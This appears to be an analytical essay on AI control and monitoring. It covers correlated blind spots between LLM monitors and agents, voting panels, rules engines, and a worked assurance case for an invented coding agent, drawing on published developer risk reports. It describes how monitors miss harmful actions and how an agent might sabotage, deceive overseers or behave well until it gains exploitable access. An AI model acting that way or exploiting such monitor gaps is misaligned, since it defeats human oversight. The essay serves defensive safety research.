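A monitor has a blind spot if it can't detect a certain kind of harm. It shows favouritism if it can detect the harm but rates an output more leniently because the output resembles its own. The two are hard to tell apart in practice.

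Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. When the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

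Blind spots could produce much of this apparent favouritism. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and attribute this to shared errors. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

Operators need to know which problem they have, because the remedies differ. Hiding the agent's explanations from the monitor, as Anthropic does in auto mode, may reduce favouritism, but it won't help a monitor that can't recognise that a piece of code is insecure.

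The evidence is mixed on whether models become more similar as they improve across generations. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, weaker open-weight models failed most alike, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed least like the others.

Even if the trend continues, the number of shared errors may fall. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of harmful actions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and two newer models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The share of harmful actions that both models miss falls from 8.8% in the older pair to 3.1% in the newer pair. But in the newer pair, the second model catches only 38% of the first one's misses, compared with 56% in the older pair.

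### A smaller relative or another developer's model

The most convenient monitor is often a smaller model from the same family as the agent. The developer already has it, can run it on every action with little compute, can inspect its internal signals, and doesn't have to send code to anyone else. Its limited capability is also a reason to trust it.

However, the monitor probably learned from much of the same text as the agent, by similar methods, and perhaps from the agent's outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that identifies such shared training as a source of similar behaviour, even across model families. If the agent makes a mistake because its training never covered something, a smaller, related model is unlikely to avoid it. Shared training could also give both models the same unwanted tendency, so the monitor's loyalty isn't independent of the agent's.

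The measured benefit of using a monitor from another developer is small. Gorbett and colleagues read 15 models' judgements of true and false claims from their internal signals. Pairs from different families had a lower error correlation (0.26) than pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, 8.9% instead of 9.8%, and with another way of reading the signals it was slightly higher. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models when they estimated quantities.

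A slightly less accurate outsider can cancel out the benefit. For two reviewers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a company's existing monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. The company could add a related model that also misses 10%, or an outside model that misses 15%. The related model's misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the existing monitor's, and the outside model's have a correlation of 0.26. The existing monitor and the added model would both miss 4.2% of harmful actions if the company chose the related model, and 4.3% if it chose the outside one.

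The company would also have to show its code and logs to a competitor, and usually couldn't inspect the outside model's internals. The best argument for an outside monitor may be that an unwanted tendency caused by one company's training methods is less likely to appear in another company's model.

### Several monitors and a vote

Adding more monitors raises the question of how many must flag an action before the software blocks it. Suppose three monitors each have a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and all their errors are independent:

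| Rule for blocking | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags the action | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If the monitors always made the same errors, every rule would give 10% and 1%, and the company would be paying for three monitors to get the results of one. Real panels fall in between. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

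A majority vote can even do worse than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Operators don't always need to know which monitor is right, because they can hold an action when any monitor flags it and let a person decide, provided that there aren't too many false alarms. Swedish State Railways used a similar rule with two separately written signalling programs, turning the signals red if the programs' results differed.

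*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a much larger gain from a panel of models that reviews an agent's changes to cloud systems. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can consult different data, and some roles have a veto. On the paper's own test scenarios, excluding ambiguous ones, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds per change.

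These scenarios may be easier than real cases, but they also differ from Kohli's design in the evidence each monitor has, which could matter. Kohli's nine judges all read the same sentences and answered the same question, whereas a database administrator who can look up whether a backup exists has evidence that a security auditor lacks, even if the same model plays both roles. Operators may therefore gain more by giving monitors different evidence than by buying them from different companies.

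### Checks that are not learned

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out that a second model used as a reviewer often shares the first one's training and blind spots. Operators can avoid shared training by using a check that isn't trained. The paper describes a system for engineering and space operations in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine compares each important action with hard limits, and established physics software makes the final decision.

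A rules engine can't pick up misconceptions from a language model's training data, and its errors on a given rule don't depend on how convincing an action looks. But people have to write and maintain the rules, which cover only harms they can specify. A learned monitor would still have to judge everything else.

Rules and a learned monitor can also fail together if they are based on the same specification. Kekatos and colleagues found that their rule on where records may go didn't cover three of the agent's tools. If an engineer used the same incomplete list of tools to write a monitor's instructions, the monitor might ignore those tools too. A second engineer probably wouldn't notice the gap if they worked from that list, but might if they worked from the agent's actual permissions.

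## What would an assurance case for a learned monitor have to show?

Operators who want to rely on a trained monitor can test its isolation and measure its error rates and how often it fails together with the agent. An assurance case has to connect this evidence to a safety claim and state which parts of the claim lack support. Complete examples are rare. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which covers research on validating AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards but don't connect requirements, simulations and operational evidence in a form auditors could use.

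### A web shop and its coding agent

Here is a skeleton of such a case for an invented deployment. A company uses a coding agent to maintain its web shop's software. The agent edits its own copy of the code, and only a short conventional program, the gate, can put a change into the live version. The gate rejects any change outside a list of permitted folders. A smaller model from the agent's family, the monitor, reads each remaining change together with the task. The gate holds a flagged change until a person approves it, and rejects it if nobody answers within four hours. Unflagged changes go live automatically.

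The company wants to claim that the agent's changes have less than a 1% chance of causing serious harm in the next three months. The time limit follows *Safety Cases* (2024), in which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapt assurance cases to the risk of catastrophes from advanced AI. Their claims cover a fixed "deployment window", after which somebody has to reassess the system. They also ask developers to replace general terms such as "serious harm" with specific outcomes, so the company might list a leak of customer data and the loss of paid orders.

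### Going through ENTRUST's claims

ENTRUST's argument pattern relies on complete and formal requirements, but Calinescu and colleagues leave the completeness of those requirements to the assurance case for the wider system. The company has no such wider case. Its rule about folders is formal, but "no change may leak customer data" is only a sentence in the monitor's instructions. Nobody can show that the instructions cover every change the company would regret.

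The pattern also needs a list of failure modes. Engineers know the common ways a sensor fails, but an agent may misunderstand a task, exceed its permissions or sabotage the shop. Clymer and colleagues assume that an untrusted agent pursues its best available plan for causing harm. A team of testers then looks for such plans and checks whether the safeguards would stop them. This works only if the testers are about as good at finding plans as the agent is, which becomes harder to show as agents improve. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, because the people who assess a safety case may not notice what it leaves out.

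ENTRUST's engineers argue that the supervisor is free of error. The company can argue this for the gate, which is small enough to model-check, but for the monitor it can only estimate an error rate. The rate that matters is for the whole path from a harmful change to a person who stops it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of seriously harmful changes and the reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see. Together they stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and 28% go live. To keep the expected number of such changes below 0.01 in three months, the agent may propose at most

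0.01 / 0.28 ≈ 0.036

of them in that time, or about one every seven years. Without any monitoring, the limit would be one every 25 years. Monitoring therefore helps, but most of the claim depends on the agent very rarely proposing serious harm.

ENTRUST assumes that the supervised system works properly, but the company can't assume this about the agent. It can instead make the weaker claim that the agent can reach the live software only through the gate and can't alter the gate, the monitor or their records. Failed attempts to break the isolation can support this claim but can't prove it.

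ENTRUST's loop uses PRISM to check that a new configuration meets the requirements before switching to it. The company's configuration lists the versions of both models, the monitor's instructions and threshold, the gate's rules and the agent's tools. Software can confirm that the versions in use are the ones the company tested, but the company can only estimate whether those tests justify the claim.

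The company's best evidence is for the fallback. Rejecting a change leaves the live software as it was, and a model checker can establish that the gate never releases a change without the required approval. Calinescu and colleagues recommend starting a self-adaptive system in its fail-safe configuration, so their underwater vehicle starts at zero speed with every sensor off. The company's gate could similarly reject everything until it confirms that the monitor is running. The fallback is weaker once a change is live, because restoring the old code doesn't recover leaked data.

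| Claim | What it can rest on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are complete and formal | Nothing at present | No formal definition covers every harmful change |
| Engineers have identified the failure modes | Estimate | Testers can't show that they have found every plan |
| The gate is free of error | Proof | The proof assumes that the computer runs the gate correctly |
| The monitor is free of error | Estimate of its error rate | The test cases may differ from real harmful changes |
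| The agent is free of error | Nothing at present | The company claims isolation instead, which rests on testing |
| The current configuration is verified | Testing | A matching version number doesn't make the tests adequate |
| The fallback always works | Proof until a change goes live, then testing | Some harm is irreversible |

### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument for the coding agent would be that it couldn't cause serious harm even without restrictions. A control argument would be that it could cause such harm, but the safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument would be that it behaves as intended even when it has the chance to cause harm. A deference argument would rely on the judgment of an AI adviser that is at least as credible as a human expert.

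The skeleton is mainly a control argument, but a control argument can't justify all of it. In Clymer and colleagues' example of a "watchdog" model that reviews an agent, the control argument covers only the agent. The watchdog's reliability "must be justified with a trustworthiness argument". The company trusts its monitor on the grounds that it is too weak to plan a deception, which is an inability argument. That weakness makes deliberate betrayal less likely, but the company still has to show that the monitor flags what it should. The agent needs a trustworthiness argument too, because the 1% claim holds only if the agent hardly ever proposes serious harm.

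*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two arguments that monitoring an agent's reasoning can support: a control case, in which the monitor catches reasoning that points towards a harmful goal, and a trustworthiness case, in which a search finds no such reasoning. The paper also warns that a case may turn out to rest on deference. The company's case could do so if its reviewers could no longer follow the agent's code and approved whatever the monitor passed.

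Clymer and colleagues rate monitoring as practical and potentially strong, but only weak to moderate in scalability. A "moderate" rating means that an argument would still work for AI that automates half of all cognitive tasks in a large economy, weighted by economic value. They expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control and trustworthiness arguments, and eventually on deference arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established, but says the other three kinds lack well-established methods.

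### What developers have argued since 2025

Anthropic's published reports follow roughly this progression. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of autonomous actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) based this on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, it was weak at deception on them, and it had no consistent dangerous goals. The first two are inability arguments and the third is a trustworthiness argument. Monitoring was a supporting safeguard.

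By April 2026, an assurance case could no longer rely as heavily on a model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the report considers. Its argument has two "pillars": whether the model would attempt such actions, and whether monitoring and security would let them succeed. Clymer and colleagues call these trustworthiness and control. If the chance of an attempt were 1% and the chance of its success 10%, the overall risk would be 0.1%.

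This multiplication is valid, but one fault could make both numbers too low. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists monitoring of internal and external use among the sources for the company's assessment of the model's alignment. If a monitor had a blind spot, attempts would look rarer and detection would look better than they really were.

The monitoring in the April report is close to the skeleton, since Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model, reviews Mythos Preview. One monitor reads all of Mythos Preview's extended reasoning from the most common agent setups. Another, which also reads the prompts, covers a quarter of the exchanges in which those agents take actions. Each flags about 1% of the traffic it reads. After further filtering, researchers read around 50 transcripts a week.

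Anthropic reports much better evidence for the first stage than for the whole path. In a simple test of the later filters, researchers hid five transcripts with harmful behaviour in a day's traffic, and four got through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Two real incidents, in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, set off the monitor, but the filters then screened them out. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its investigations would deal with a misaligned model after a detection.

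These monitors review actions after the model has taken them, so they can't prevent the first harmful action. Anthropic argues that a model that acted once would probably act again. Suppose a model gets *n* good opportunities for harm and takes each with probability *p*, independently. The chance that it acts exactly once is

*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that the model acts exactly once is at most 44% with three opportunities, and this limit approaches 37% as *n* grows. The model is therefore more likely to either never act or act at least twice. Wan and colleagues showed that repeated attempts help an agent get past a gate that has to block every one, but repeated attempts help people when they need to catch only one. This argument applies only to harm that people can still repair, and it assumes the model's decisions are roughly independent.

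Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also said the errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised the estimate from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

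### Who supervises the monitor?

The company could add a second model to check the monitor, but then it would need a reason to trust the second model. Self-adaptive systems can also have several layers, each managing the one beneath it. Weyns notes that most have a single layer, and that those with more usually add only one or two. An added layer typically has a different task, such as planning long-term strategy while the layer below reacts quickly. Engineers don't need the added layer to show that the lower one works, because they can verify the lower one directly. Nobody can directly verify a language-model monitor, so adding another layer is tempting.

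Whether the second layer adds assurance depends on what it can observe and why anyone trusts it. If it is another model that checks the same change for the same problems, it may miss what the monitor misses, and the company has to justify trust in two models instead of one. A simple program can add more assurance. For instance, it could submit a known harmful change every hour and raise an alarm if the monitor didn't flag it, while the gate kept the change from going live. This wouldn't detect subtle errors, but it would detect within an hour that the monitor had stopped working, and engineers could check all of the program's code.

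A second reviewer can catch some of the monitor's misses only if it reads changes the monitor didn't flag. If it only filters the monitor's flags, as the later stages at Anthropic do, it saves people time but can only lower the share of harmful actions that reach them.

Anthropic's checks on its own automated tools show the regress in practice, because they relied largely on one model to assess whether another was an honest monitor. Its researchers made Mythos Preview the monitor in situations where a misaligned model might overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. They observed nothing concerning, but models wrote the scenarios, which Anthropic considers probably not very realistic, and Opus 4.6 did most of the grading.

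Anthropic also had people spend tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. The readers found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately tampered with the scores. This is better evidence about the scoring than another model's approval, although people can read only a small part of the traffic and may not recognise every problem.

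People at the end of the chain also need to know what the supervisor's report is based on. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who used AI agents to build and run a software platform. Testing changes in a staging environment worked well for behaviour the operator could see, but the clearest failures involved less visible matters such as backups, automated recovery and whether the monitoring was complete. The paper concludes that people who delegate supervision have to ask what the supervisor observed and what conclusions its output supports. In the web shop, "no flags today" could mean that the monitor read 400 changes and found nothing wrong, or that it crashed early in the day, so the gate's records should show which happened.

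### Permission that expires

A sound assurance case can become out of date when somebody replaces a model. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that makes an agent's permission to act depend on current evidence. The paper presents the contract as a form of MAPE-K in which the agent is the managed system and the loop adapts the agent's authority.

Under the contract, an action is blocked if any mandatory check has failed or has not been run, however good the other results are. Adding up risk scores doesn't guarantee this. Zabolotnii gives an example in which three risks have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system intervenes at a total of 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being an attempt to obtain a password, and no other risk, scores 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 and gets through.

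An approval is valid only for the versions of the change and the rules that the reviewer saw. It lapses if the agent later edits the change or somebody updates the rules. If no qualified reviewer can answer in time, the action waits or stops, and the software must never approve it automatically.

In 18 short scenarios written to test these rules, the full contract gave the intended result every time. A version that looked only at the current checks was right in 12, one that accepted old approvals after a change in 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available in 16. The scenarios show that each rule affects the results, but Zabolotnii wrote them himself. In a separate test with 24 invented episodes, a conventional system with the same information did as well as the contract.

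Strict rules can't make up for a missing check. An AI model from another developer, which hadn't seen the checks, wrote 124 test changes for a coding agent. Of the 62 harmful changes the checks were supposed to catch, 16 got through. Zabolotnii had earlier reported results on 280 cases of his own, but most turned out to be near-copies, so he rebuilt the set with 174 distinct cases.

One of the contract's rules forbids a learned component from authorising an action with serious consequences. The web shop skeleton breaks this rule, because a change goes live whenever the monitor doesn't flag it. To comply, the company could have the gate send a person every change to payment or login code, whatever the monitor's verdict. The monitor would then add protection elsewhere without deciding whether the most dangerous changes go live. The reviewers' capacity would limit how much code the company could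 treat this way.

### Changing the monitor or the agent

In Weyns's model, people initiate changes to the managing system, to fix a fault or change the goals. Zabolotnii's contract likewise forbids a learned component to alter the limits on its own authority. This rule can be awkward to enforce in a company whose agents write much of its software. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview in its work on security and deployment safeguards. The web shop should keep the gate and the monitor's instructions outside the folders that the agent can change. The agent may suggest improvements, but people should test and approve them.

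People can also invalidate the evidence by changing the monitor. Anthropic regularly updates the filters behind its monitors without measuring how the updates affect the share of harmful transcripts the filters let through. The four-in-five result therefore applies only to the version the researchers tested.

| What the company changes | What lapses | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The monitor's error rates, the reviewers' success rate, the isolation tests, and the estimate of how often the agent proposes harm | The proof about the gate, and the argument that the monitor is too weak to plan a deception |
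| The monitor | Its error rates and the reasons for trusting it | The proof about the gate, and the estimate of how often the agent proposes harm |
| The monitor's instructions | Its error rates | The proof about the gate, and the argument from the monitor's limited capability |
| The monitor's threshold | Its error rates, which the company can recalculate from stored scores | Everything that doesn't depend on those rates |
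| The agent's tools | The list of failure modes, the isolation tests, and the monitor's error rates on actions with the new tools | The monitor's error rates on familiar actions, if the agent still uses the old tools in the same way |

As in Simplex, the proof still holds if the company replaces the agent, but the measured error rates no longer apply. Repeating the old test would add no information, because the same monitor would be reading the same changes. The company needs new test cases that resemble what the new agent would do. If it replaces the monitor instead, it can rerun its existing cases and compare the results.

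OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which earlier safety evidence no longer applied. Some employees were given access to a model that could work on one task for very long periods, and it took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. Checking single actions was not enough, because a series of steps could be harmful even when each looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access, based new evaluations on the incidents, and built a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can pause the work.

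To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low severity. It then restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks before publishing its account. The replays are useful evidence because they start from real incidents, but the model didn't necessarily repeat the same action each time, and the test covered only problems OpenAI already knew about.

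Clymer and colleagues recommend introducing a new system in stages and withdrawing permission when new evidence contradicts the safety case. The web shop could at first let a new agent change only the product pages, with a person reading every change, and extend its access as results accumulate. If ordinary mistakes become more common with wider access, the company has a good chance of noticing before several safeguards fail together. But a misaligned agent could behave well at every stage until it had access worth exploiting, and the company could not detect this from its earlier record.
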